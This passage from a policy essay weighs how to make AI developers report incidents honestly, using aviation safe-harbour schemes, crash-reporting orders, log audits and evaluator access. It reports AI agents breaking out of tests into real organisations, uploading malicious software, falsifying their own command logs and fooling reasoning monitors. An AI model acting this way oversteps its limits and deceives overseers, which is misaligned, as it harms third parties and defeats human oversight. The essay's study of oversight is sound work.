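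A lower bar could also overwhelm regulators with trivial reports. Anthropic's search in July covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which models had reached real organisations. If the law required a report for every run in which a model broke any limit, and 1% of runs did, Anthropic would have had to file 1,410 reports from its cybersecurity tests alone. Officials could easily miss the three incidents involving real organisations.

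The Frontier Model Forum, worried about trivial reports, would leave most near misses to voluntary sharing, while GovAI would make reporting them compulsory. Experience in shipping supports the Forum's worry, but many of the ships had a quota of reports to fill. A duty to report every event of a defined kind sets no minimum number of reports and gives no credit for filing more.

A workable compromise would be to require individual reports for a short list of events, such as an agent escaping its test environment or entering someone else's system, and periodic totals for the rest. Regulators would then receive three detailed reports from Anthropic's tests and one total for the other broken limits. But developers would have a new reason to classify incidents as minor, because they would have to count minor incidents but not explain them.

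## Protecting those who report

A duty to report achieves little if the only people who know about an incident expect punishment for admitting it. Aviation has worked on this problem for fifty years. Its protection for individuals has lasted well, but in 2007 an airline badly abused a similar protection for companies.

### Reporting to NASA instead of the regulator

On December 1, 1974, the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport in Virginia misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. The plane hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

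The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme the following year. According to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA, the FAA expected pilots to distrust a programme run by the agency that punishes them. It therefore asked NASA to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened in April 1976.

Suppose a pilot accidentally climbs above the altitude that controllers gave her. She sends NASA a report with her name on a detachable strip. Analysts screen the report and may phone her for details. NASA then time-stamps the strip and returns it to her without keeping a copy. It also removes anything that could identify the people involved and destroys the original report. If the FAA hears about the mistake from somebody else, she can use the strip to prove that she reported it. The FAA may still find that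 she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets the conditions for this waiver. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the person reporting it must have sent the report within ten days of the violation or of when they should have noticed it. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or cases that show a lack of competence. It also does not apply if the FAA has found that the person broke its rules in the previous five years.

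Each part of the system answers a different fear:

| Part of the system | Fear that it answers |
|---|---|
| NASA receives the reports, and its analysts may not also work for the FAA or an airline | "My regulator or my employer will read this" |
| NASA returns the name strip and destroys the original | "Somebody will trace this to me later" |
| The FAA may not use the report as evidence | "My own words will convict me" |
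| The FAA waives penalties for inadvertent violations | "The FAA may find out anyway, so I gain nothing by reporting" |
| NASA passes on reports of crimes and accidents with the names attached | The public's fear that people will use reports to escape responsibility for a disaster |

Pilots can't do much to exploit this. Each waiver covers only the incident in the report, so a pilot who reports ten trivial mistakes gets no protection for a serious one she doesn't report. Pilots can report as often as they like, but once the FAA has found that a pilot committed a violation, she can't use the waiver again for five years.

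NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early years and now generally receives more than 10,000. The total has passed 2.3 million. These numbers show that people trust the system, but they are a poor measure of how safe flying is. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* shows that reports fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic.

The reports lead to fixes. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots could misread in bad weather. NASA has issued more than 8,150 such alerts, roughly one for every 280 reports, but nobody knows how many crashes the system has prevented. NASA can't order anyone to fix anything, and its *ASRS Database Online* warns that the agency does not verify the reports.

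Protection can also shield unsafe staff. Safety+Health's *OIG* describes an inspector general's warning that a similar programme for air traffic controllers made it harder for the FAA to discipline or remove unsafe staff who had reported their own involvement in serious events.

### Europe's duty to report

The European Union combines protection with a legal duty to report. Under Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, pilots, engineers, controllers and certain other staff must report events that may pose a significant risk to aviation safety. They have 72 hours to do so, and their organisation then has another 72 hours to tell the authorities. They can report other events voluntarily.

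Authorities may not start proceedings over an unintentional breach that they know about only from the report, and employers may not punish staff for reporting it. This protection does not cover wilful misconduct or severe disregard of an obvious risk, and national criminal law still applies.

The American waiver is more generous in one respect, because it still applies if the regulator hears about the mistake from somebody else. NASA also keeps the reporter's name from the employer, whereas European staff usually report to their employer and rely on a ban on retaliation. A ban protects them less than anonymity would, since a manager can usually find another reason to pass somebody over for promotion. But under the European system, the employer learns about the problem directly and can fix it.

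The duty to report makes it easier for a pilot to explain to colleagues why she reported an embarrassing event. But nobody can enforce that duty for a mistake that only she noticed, so reporting in Europe still depends on people trusting that they will be protected.

### How Southwest Airlines used a safe harbour

The FAA's Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program offers American airlines a safe harbour, a promise of reduced or no penalty for those who report under set conditions. The airline reports its own violation directly to the FAA, under its own name, and pays no fine if it meets the conditions. In 2007, an FAA circular required the airline to report immediately, before the agency learned of the violation by other means. The violation had to be inadvertent, and the airline had to correct the cause.

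On March 14, 2007, Southwest discovered that 46 of its Boeing 737s had missed inspections for cracks in the fuselage. The FAA had ordered these inspections because of a 1988 accident in which an Aloha Airlines 737 lost a large part of its fuselage in flight and one person died. Aircraft that miss such an inspection are not allowed to fly.

The US Department of Transportation (DOT) inspector general investigated what happened next. According to the office's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008), Southwest notified the FAA's principal maintenance inspector on March 15. He encouraged Southwest to make a formal disclosure, which would protect it from penalties, but did not ground the aircraft. The FAA accepted the disclosure on March 19.

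Southwest stated at the time that it had inspected or grounded all the affected aircraft, but it was still flying some of them. Those aircraft made 1,451 flights, carrying an estimated 145,000 passengers, in the eight days after Southwest first told the FAA. Several landed more than once at airports where mechanics could have inspected them. When Southwest did inspect the aircraft, it found cracks in five.

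The inspector later admitted, "I permitted unairworthy SWA aircraft to operate in revenue service", and explained that he had feared negative consequences for the FAA if he grounded the aircraft (Stimpson, Babbitt and colleagues, 2008, *Managing Risks in Civil Aviation*).

Southwest's abuse was different from confessing to something trivial, because the violation it disclosed was serious. It may have missed the inspections by mistake, and the safe harbour covered only mistakes. But it kept flying the aircraft after it knew about the problem, so the safe harbour should not have covered those later flights.

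The inspector general found several reasons why the FAA failed to stop this:

- The same inspector could accept a disclosure and close the case without review by his manager.
- Southwest's manager for dealing with the FAA had previously worked under that inspector at the agency. He had moved to the airline in just two weeks.
- Southwest violated four safety directives a total of eight times between December 2006 and spring 2008. The FAA kept accepting its disclosures without making sure that it had fixed the underlying problem.
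- The FAA had not reviewed Southwest's system for complying with such directives since 1999.

The FAA was therefore relying on the airline to report its own violations while neglecting the inspections that could have checked those reports. It sought a $10.2 million fine in March 2008, a year after accepting the disclosure. By then two of its own inspectors had taken the matter to Congress.

### Good rules that the FAA did not follow

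Stimpson and colleagues, a panel appointed by the transport secretary, compared the FAA's conditions for companies with those of nine other federal agencies:

| Condition for protection | Other agencies using it, out of nine | FAA in 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| The company has corrected the violation and its cause | 5 | Yes |
| The regulator had not detected it and was not about to | 5 | Yes |
| The company found or disclosed it promptly | 4 | Yes |
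| It was not a crime or a deliberate act | 3 | Yes |
| The company had a good record | 3 | No |
| It caused no actual harm | 2 | Yes |
| It did not show a lack of qualification or training | 1 | Yes |

The FAA used six of the seven conditions, so its rules were stricter than those of most other agencies. The panel concluded that the rules were adequate and that any problem lay in how the FAA applied them. It wanted to keep the programme, because the people directly involved are often the only ones who know about a near miss. But it advised the FAA never to use the number of disclosures as a measure of performance or risk.

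The FAA began to require an office manager and a senior airline official to sign off on each disclosure. It also agreed that, for two years after leaving, former inspectors could not represent an airline they had overseen. It refused to rotate supervising inspectors between offices, citing the cost and the disruption to families. A 2012 law then required the FAA to check that neither its inspectors nor the airline had previously reported a violation with the same root cause.

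For its 2014 report *Further Actions Are Needed To Improve FAA's Oversight*, the DOT Office of Inspector General examined 110 disclosures from ten airlines. Managers were now approving the disclosures, but 77 of the files contained no details of any follow-up by inspectors. Some inspectors said they had recorded their checks elsewhere, so fewer checks may have been missed. Still, 42 files lacked enough information to show that the airline's fix was in place and working.

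At eight of the ten FAA offices, inspectors relied mainly on memory and experience to spot repeat violations, although many offices had high staff turnover. One new inspector accepted three disclosures about flights with too few flight attendants before realising that the FAA had already accepted nine similar ones. Three airlines had skipped the audits they were supposed to do to check their own fixes.

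The FAA's current rules, in *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2024), give companies 24 hours after detecting a violation to report it. They exclude reckless violations as well as intentional ones. If the FAA rejects a disclosure for not meeting the conditions, the agency can use the report as evidence against the company. This discourages false claims but may also deter an honest company that is unsure whether it qualifies.

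### What could work for AI

NASA can hide pilots' identities because so many pilots send it reports. Airline and air taxi pilots sent 4,695 in February 2026. By contrast, Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that three companies provide the models for more than 80% of AI deployments. Readers of a report about models that broke into Hugging Face would recognise OpenAI even if its name were removed.

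An anonymous system would suit businesses that use AI agents much better, because there are many more of them. Trout and colleagues propose a voluntary, anonymised database at NIST, modelled on the ASRS, alongside compulsory disclosure of severe incidents. NIST sets standards and doesn't fine AI companies, so it could play a role like NASA's. A retailer could report that an agent had deleted its stock records without its customers finding out. To be useful, the report would still need to name the model, just as a report about a faulty aircraft needs to name the type. Naming the model would identify its developer, though the retailer would stay anonymous.

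This database would reveal few incidents from a developer's own tests, which only the developer's staff can see. An engineer there could report to a neutral body, but she has no licence for a regulator to suspend, so a waiver like the pilots' would help her little. She is more likely to fear losing her job. If only ten people knew about the incident, removing her name from the report might not hide her identity from her employer, so she would also need whistleblower protection.

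A developer that reports as a company is in much the same position as Southwest, though it may have even less reason of its own to be careful. Stimpson and colleagues point out that a crash is a business disaster for an airline, so the airline's interests overlap with the public's. But when an AI agent breaks into another organisation's systems, much of the harm falls on those outside the company that developed it.

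When there are only a few companies to oversee, officials can also more easily become too close to them. Most of the FAA's airline inspectors dealt with a single airline full time, often for years. A regulator overseeing only a few frontier developers would find it hard to avoid the same arrangement, so it would need somebody outside that relationship to approve each grant of protection.

### Confidentiality and the public's interest

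The Southwest case gives evidence for both confidentiality and publicity. Stimpson and colleagues concluded that participation in the FAA's voluntary programmes depends on confidentiality. After the congressional hearings, some airlines told the panel that their employees were submitting far fewer safety reports, although reporting largely recovered within months. But the inspector general found that the FAA began wider reviews, which one of its inspectors had been urging since 2006, only after the details of Southwest's disclosure became public. Otherwise, the FAA might have continued to accept disclosures without checking them.

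The FAA still protects airlines' disclosures from public release. Similar secrecy for AI companies would make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a regulator was doing its job. Yearly anonymised summaries, like those the state laws require, are a poor compromise because there are so few developers that any summary detailed enough to be useful would identify the company.

Delayed publication would be better. The regulator and anyone whose systems the incident affected would hear about it immediately. The public would get a full account, with the developer's name, once the weakness was fixed or a set deadline had passed. The delay would prevent attackers from exploiting an open weakness, and the incident would still become public.

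Injured people's right to sue raises a separate problem. A regulator can waive its own fines without taking away anyone's right to compensation, but the threat of lawsuits may still keep the company quiet. In the earlier example, waiving a $30 million fine was not enough to make the firm disclose a serious incident. Suppose the other $70 million that disclosure would cost it consists of $25 million in lost business and $45 million in compensation:

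| Policy | Cost of disclosing | Average cost of hiding | Firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safe harbour | $100 million | $60 million | Hide |
| Waive the fine | $70 million | $60 million | Hide |
| Waive the fine and keep the report confidential | $45 million | $60 million | Disclose |
| Waive the fine, publish the report and raise the extra penalty for hiding from $200 million to $300 million | $70 million | $80 million | Disclose |

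Neither of the last two policies requires injured people to give up their compensation. But confidentiality works only if the company has to tell them about the incident, since people can't sue over harm they don't know about. Some of them may talk to journalists, so the company would probably lose some business anyway. The heavier penalty for hiding incidents keeps the public informed, and it would be the better choice if legislators are willing to impose it.

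Injured people also need evidence. NASA can destroy its original reports because its reporting system excludes accidents, which other bodies investigate. An AI reporting system that covered serious incidents could not safely do the same. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) note that legal proceedings may require verifiable forensic evidence, and that the EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs may expire before anyone recognises some attacks. They also warn that reports could leak and that attackers could target the reporting system itself. A sensible system would keep the report confidential for a time but require the developer to preserve the underlying logs, which a court could order it to hand over.

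### Conditions for an AI safe harbour

Four conditions would make it much harder for a developer to buy immunity for serious incidents with small confessions.

To keep its protection, a developer should send a short notice soon after it detects an incident and a full report later. The FAA allows 24 hours for the notice and normally ten working days for the report. Anthropic took about three days to contact the organisations its models had broken into, so it would have missed a 24-hour deadline but roughly met a 72-hour one. OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach and would have missed both deadlines. The deadline should run from detection, so that a developer that searches its old logs does not lose protection for what it finds there.

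Protection should cover only the incident that the AI developer describes, and the developer should have to list any other incidents it knows of with the same cause. If it leaves out incidents it knew about, it should lose its protection. It should also have to correct its report when it learns more, but it should not lose protection for an honest mistake. The FAA's rules are weaker. If the FAA later discovers that similar violations happened before a disclosure, it does not reopen the case as long as the airline carried out the agreed fix.

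A company should get a smaller penalty reduction, or none, for reporting an incident that a regulator, victim or journalist was already about to expose. But the rule should allow for partial discovery. Hugging Face did not know whose agent had attacked it, so OpenAI's admission was still useful.

To correct a reported failure, the developer should stop the behaviour immediately, warn anyone affected and later show that the problem is fixed. Showing that a fix works is harder for AI than for a missed inspection, because a model's tendency to overstep its limits may return in the next version. Repeat incidents are also difficult to define, because the definition depends on how broadly the regulator describes the root cause. Almost every incident would be a repeat if the root cause were "the model ignored a limit", but almost none would be if it were one faulty setting in one test.

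Along with these conditions, the safe harbour should exclude deliberate or reckless conduct, but not serious harm. Aviation can exclude accidents because a crash is very hard to hide and independent investigators will examine it anyway. An AI developer may be able to hide a serious incident, so excluding it would repeat the EPA Audit Policy's mistake of offering no incentive to report the gravest cases. Reducing the fine would give the developer some incentive to report while still penalising it.

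With these limits, a developer that reported 50 small incidents would be protected for those 50 but not for a serious one it had left out. The regulator would still have to check whether the list was complete, and the developer's reports should not make it less likely to do so.

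## Checking the record and changing what earns credit

To find out whether a list of incidents is complete, an assurer needs evidence beyond what the firm selects. This evidence can come from raw logs, other organisations that saw the same event, records that are hard to alter, test events the assurer plants, or the firm's staff. Each source raises p, the chance that outsiders discover a hidden incident. In the earlier example, the firm disclosed its serious incident once p reached a third.

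### Random samples of raw logs

Suppose a firm's monitors flagged 10,000 runs last year as possible problems, and staff added some to the incident list. Many auditors would sample from that list. A more sceptical auditor would pick runs at random from all 10,000 and read the logs herself.

If 20 of the runs contain serious incidents that the firm never reported, a sample of 500 has a 95% chance of missing any particular one. It misses all 20 with a probability of about 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so it finds at least one with a probability of about 64%. Raising that to 95% takes about 1,400 runs. The chances are much worse if the firm is hiding fewer incidents:

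| Runs the auditor reads | Firm hides 1 incident | Firm hides 5 | Firm hides 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5% | 23% | 64% |
| 1,400 | 14% | 53% | 95% |
| 5,000 | 50% | 97% | Almost 100% |

Sampling is therefore a good way to catch a firm that habitually hides incidents, but it is likely to miss a single hidden disaster.

These figures also assume that the auditor recognises every incident she reads. If she recognises only half, her chance of finding at least one of the 20 in a sample of 500 runs falls to about 40%. Even if she recognises every incident and finds none in the sample, the other 9,500 runs could plausibly contain almost 60.

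Real incidents can be rarer still. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in July 2026 and found six affected runs, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. A random sample of 500 runs would have had a 2% chance of including any of the six. Raising that chance to 95% would have required a sample of more than 55,000.

An auditor can improve her chances by reading more of the runs that look risky. In its wider search, Anthropic first scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and then had its model Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. An auditor could take most of her sample from a group like that.

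She should still read some of the rest, because filters make mistakes. Anthropic tested whether new monitors that read models' reasoning would have caught its break-ins. The monitors missed the one Anthropic found most worrying, in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library. The model's reasoning had led them to conclude that everything was happening in a simulation.

The auditor also needs a complete set of logs to sample from. Anthropic overlooked its fourth break-in because its first search left out a set of transcripts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a larger gap. For almost a year, until April 2026, Anthropic's filters did not run on the platforms where roughly 50,000 outside workers chatted with its models to give feedback. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off the logging of suspicious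 chats. An auditor who asked for the flagged chats from those platforms would have received none, and might have taken that as a good sign. She would have needed the raw transcripts to see what the workers had asked.

### Reports from victims, hosts and evaluators

A law or contract could require everyone who sees a serious incident to report it to the same body. Besides the developer, these observers might include the victim, the company hosting the affected system and any outside laboratory running the test. If a victim reports a break-in and the developer does not, the assurer knows which questions to ask. Separate reports also allow the use of capture–recapture to estimate how many incidents went unreported.

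Extra reporters can add incidents and details that would otherwise be missed. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the US reach the FAA's reporting systems. Most reports come through one main system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supply 7% of the reports and add information to another 7% that somebody else also filed. In a hospital emergency department, staff identified most new incidents, but patients, their families and risk managers identified some that staff had not.

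A bird strike usually leaves a mark on the aircraft, but the victim of an AI break-in may notice nothing. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed their break-ins, so a duty to report would have made no difference in either case. Victims may also be unable to tell whose agent attacked them, as Hugging Face initially was.

Outside evaluators are better placed to check the record because they have the logs. AISI published its account of Mythos 5's attempts to trick real people on August 4. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed 80 days later, alongside an independent report. Anthropic could examine its model more closely than AISI could, but it could not omit or understate the event without contradicting AISI's published account.

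AISI is a government body and does not need Anthropic's business. A commercial laboratory might need it, and could share the blame if it had set up the test badly. One outside partner built all the tests in which Anthropic's models broke into other organisations. A duty to report would need to override any confidentiality clause in such a partner's contract with the developer.

### The crash-reporting order for automated cars

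The closest existing model is an order that NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, issued in June 2021. It requires named companies to report certain crashes involving driverless cars or advanced driver assistance. A crash involving driver assistance can be reportable if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so a company can't use the system switching itself off just before the collision as a reason not to report.

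The duty applies however the company hears about the crash, whether from the car's own data, a customer, a lawsuit or a news story. NHTSA can compare the reports with the same outside sources, and with complaints and police records. It similarly compared Cruise's written reports with the video.

These comparisons can reveal how much a company fails to notice. In its 2024 findings on Tesla's Autopilot, NHTSA noted that the company largely received automatic crash data only when an airbag or similar device had gone off. Airbags deploy in only about 18% of crashes recorded by US police. Tesla could therefore report every crash it had data on and still miss many others. A manufacturer with better data would report more crashes even if its cars were equally safe, so NHTSA warns against using the reports to rank companies.

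In August 2025 the agency also began to examine why Tesla had filed many reports months after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. The agency could not tell from the dates alone whether that was true, but they gave it a reason to ask for the underlying records.

An order like this would be harder to enforce for AI. A car crash often leaves a damaged vehicle, an insurance claim and a police report, while an agent that escapes from a test and stays inside its developer's network leaves only the developer's logs.

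### Logs that are hard to rewrite

Raw logs are useful evidence only if the firm has kept them and nobody has changed them. A common way to detect changes is to store a short code, called a hash, with each entry. The system calculates each code from the new entry and the previous code, so changing an old entry changes every code after it. If the firm sends the assurer the latest code every day, she can later recalculate the chain and see whether anyone has edited or deleted an entry.

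This makes it much harder to relabel an event. If staff recorded an escape as "critical" on Monday and as a "test finding" on Friday, both entries would stay in the record with their dates. The dates would also help the assurer tell slow detection from slow reporting.

A hash cannot show that an entry was true when the system wrote it. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face made the record list different commands from the ones they had run, and a perfect hash chain would have preserved the false entries. A hash also cannot reveal events that the system never logged, such as the suspicious chats on Anthropic's feedback platforms. It helps to also record network traffic on a separate system that the agent cannot reach.

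Companies also have to keep logs long enough for incidents to be discovered. Anthropic's fourth break-in happened in January 2026, and its staff found the transcripts in August. A company that kept logs only for the EU's six-month minimum might have deleted them by then.

### Planted events

An assurer can measure the detection share and the reporting share by planting events. With the agreement of a few senior people, she might have an agent break a limit inside a sealed copy of the firm's systems. She then checks whether the event appears in the incident record.

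Suppose she plants 20 events. The firm's internal files show that staff noticed 15 of them, and the firm reports 12 of those to her. The detection share is 75% (15 ÷ 20) and the reporting share is 80% (12 ÷ 15), so 60% of the planted events were reported. With only 20 events, this estimate is rough, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%.

There appears to be no published test of this kind at an AI company. The closest is Anthropic's check of its monitors against its own break-ins. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch such behaviour, and that the filters in one of its coding products would have blocked two of the three main incidents. This is useful evidence about detection, but Anthropic ran the check itself and already knew what the monitors had to find. It also did not test whether staff would have reported what the monitors caught.

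A planted event has to be convincing, because staff who recognise it will report it and may still hide real ones. But a convincing fake of a serious incident could lead staff to call the police or warn customers, so somebody has to be ready to stop the exercise.

The larger problem is that senior managers usually have to know about the test, so it can show whether engineers pass on bad news but not what the managers would do with it. At Uber, the hackers emailed the security chief and his team confirmed the breach, but he kept it quiet. Planted events are therefore more useful for detecting weak monitoring and frightened employees than for detecting dishonest leaders.

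### What METR learned from withheld examples

Firms can also let an assurer read what they keep from the public. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developer's wishes. Three METR researchers read the internal version, which included examples omitted from the public one. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training were good enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

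The withheld examples made them think that Anthropic's monitoring for incidents was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a reader of the public version would have been too optimistic about it. Anthropic may have had an honest reason to leave the examples out, since details of failed monitoring could help somebody evade it. But leaving them out for that reason can mislead the public just as much as leaving them out to look better.

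The review was also fairly brief and relied entirely on the internal report, so Anthropic had still chosen what the reviewers saw. The company could have vetoed publication or removed any passage. Jurkovic and colleagues say that it removed nothing and that they did not change their conclusions during its checks.

Anthropic has since given up its veto. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can require them to remove only information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data or legal advice. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

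That last right is important because a lot of evidence can be removed even under good rules. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers how much AI speeds up the company's research, not its incidents. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was free to reveal this and to list which important evidence it could and could not discuss. In its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR could state that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, apart from noted exceptions. Readers therefore have to rely more on METR's judgement, and less on published evidence, in the later report than in the earlier one.

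Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators who spent six days at OpenAI, thinks the field already relies too much on such judgement. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that companies do not make standard claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. If the evidence also stays private, other researchers cannot learn which methods work. Her objection applies less to incidents than to forecasts of risk, because whether a model broke into a particular company is a question of fact. But it applies fully to whether the incident was serious, which is harder to settle.

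Elected officials may see less than a private evaluator does. The Office of Rep. Casar complained that Anthropic had not provided information members of Congress had requested, and asked whether the company would publish all of METR's findings on its break-ins.

### Employees and the OpenAI dismissals

Employees can reveal things that no log contains, such as a decision not to investigate, and many of them may know about the same incident. More than 100 people at Cruise knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials. If each of 100 employees independently had a 1% chance of telling an outsider, the chance that at least one would do so is 63%. If fear cuts each person's chance to 0.5%, the overall chance falls to 39%. If only ten people know, each with a 1% chance of telling, the overall chance is about 10%. These figures are only illustrative, because real employees influence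 each other, but they show how much a small change in confidence can matter.

OpenAI put that confidence at risk in October 2026, when it announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press (2026) reports both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

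The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts who is right. A company may legitimately dismiss a safety employee who mishandles secrets, but it can also use a rule about secrets to punish candour. Other employees who don't know exactly what the three were dismissed for can't be sure which conversations with an evaluator are safe, and the cautious choice is to have fewer of them. The dismissals could have this effect even if OpenAI's account is accurate.

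An assurer can reduce the uncertainty by getting written permission in advance. Anthropic's agreement with METR on its break-ins lets employees share confidential information, and under the October arrangement the company encourages them to treat METR's team like colleagues. An employee who uses that channel can cite the written permission. She may still worry about her next promotion, so the assurer should routinely talk to many employees. If METR interviews 40 people, a manager will find it harder to work out who mentioned the missing incident.

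Employees can also be mistaken or have a grievance. An assurer should use their accounts to decide which logs to read, and rely on the logs where they exist.

### Four ways to give credit

Better checks help less if the assurer keeps rewarding the wrong thing. Here is how four scoring rules would deal with the ways a firm can improve its record without improving safety:

| Scoring rule | Selective disclosure | Staging | Reclassification | Concealment |
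|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit for the number of incidents reported | Pays well | Pays well | Pays well, especially splitting one event into several | Not deterred |
| Credit for a sound process | Pays a little, if the firm picks the examples | Pays a little, if a real incident counts for more than a drill | Pays if a serious label would suggest that a control failed | Not deterred |
| No credit for counts, but a heavy loss for any concealed incident | Risky if it leaves out a serious incident | Doesn't pay | Tempting, unless false labels also count as concealment | Deterred if discovery is likely enough |
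| Credit only for incidents that outside evidence confirms | Pays for incidents that outsiders can see | Invented incidents fail, but provoked ones may pass | Harder, because outsiders also describe the event | Not deterred if nobody outside saw it |

Nobody appears to have tested these rules against each other, at AI companies or elsewhere, so the comparison is based on reasoning about incentives and on partial evidence from other industries.

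Credit for counts is the worst of the four, because it rewards every small incident and gives the firm no reason to disclose a serious one. Credit for a process avoids most of the pressure to stage incidents, particularly if a good drill earns as much credit as a real response. But it doesn't affect the firm's choice about whether to disclose a serious incident.

Only the heavy loss changes that choice directly. How heavy it must be depends on what share of hidden incidents the checks discover. In the earlier example, where outsiders discovered 20% of them, the extra penalty had to reach $400 million before the firm disclosed its serious incident. At 30% it would have to reach about $233 million, and at 50% only $100 million. An auditor can withdraw a certificate, an insurer may be able to refuse a claim and a customer can leave, but most assurers cannot impose a penalty of $400 million.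 They therefore need checks that discover more of the hidden incidents.

A heavy loss can also fall on honest firms. Suppose a firm has 100 incidents whose labels are open to dispute, and the assurer wrongly treats 1% of them as concealment. The firm would face, on average, one $400 million penalty for doing nothing wrong. It would probably respond by reporting every trivial event at the highest severity, which would make the serious ones hard to find. The loss should therefore apply only to serious incidents, and only if staff knew about the event and withheld or mislabelled it.

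That limit gives firms an incentive not to look for incidents. The assurer can counter it by agreeing in advance which logs the firm will search, and by treating a skipped search as severely as a hidden incident. A firm that searched those logs but missed something should not suffer the heavy loss.

Requiring outside confirmation before a firm earns credit for reporting an incident is less safe than it sounds. When a model breaks into another company, the victim can confirm it, so the firm earns credit for an event it might have struggled to hide anyway. When a model escapes but stays inside the developer's network, no outsider can confirm it unless an auditor has access to the logs. Without that access, the firm earns no credit for disclosing the escape, even though such disclosures are the hardest to get. A firm could also earn credit by provoking a harmless incident in front of a friendly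 partner, who would truthfully confirm it.

The most promising combination is to give modest credit for a process that passes planted tests and drills, no credit for the number of incidents, and a heavy penalty for knowingly hiding a serious one. Outside evidence would be more useful for checking labels and finding omissions than for awarding points. The penalty for hiding can be smaller where a safe harbour reduces the negative consequences of disclosure.

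### What the checks cost

Reading logs takes time. Anthropic's break-in runs each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. If an auditor needed an hour on average to understand a run, six people would need almost six 40-hour weeks to review 1,400 runs. AI reviewers can read much faster, but they can be fooled, as Anthropic's monitor was. They may also share blind spots with the models they review, particularly if the developer supplies both. An assurer could have people reread a random sample of the runs the AI reviewer cleared.

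Raw logs can also contain customers' private conversations, business plans and passwords. Starting with internal tests, where many of the incidents of 2026 happened, avoids much of this problem. For logs of ordinary use, the auditor could work on the firm's own computers and take away only her findings. Users would still lose some privacy, because a stranger would be reading messages they thought nobody would see.

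Secrecy is harder to reconcile with checking. Anthropic argues, plausibly, that some safety information would help attackers or competitors, and an evaluator that leaked it would soon lose access. But the more an evaluator sees in confidence, the more the public has to trust it. In its announcement, Anthropic stresses that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. Evaluators can still come to depend on the company for access, much as the FAA's inspectors grew close to Southwest. It would be sensible to rotate them and to let another evaluator repeat some of the checks.

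Finally, people write differently when they expect an outsider to read their messages. An engineer who would have typed "this looks like an escape" may phone a colleague instead, which leaves the next investigator with less evidence. An assurer can limit this effect by routinely sampling machine logs and asking for staff messages only when she finds signs in them that somebody has hidden a serious incident. She would then miss some early evidence of motive, such as Sullivan's comment on the Uber breach, but engineers would have less reason to stop writing down what they think went wrong.
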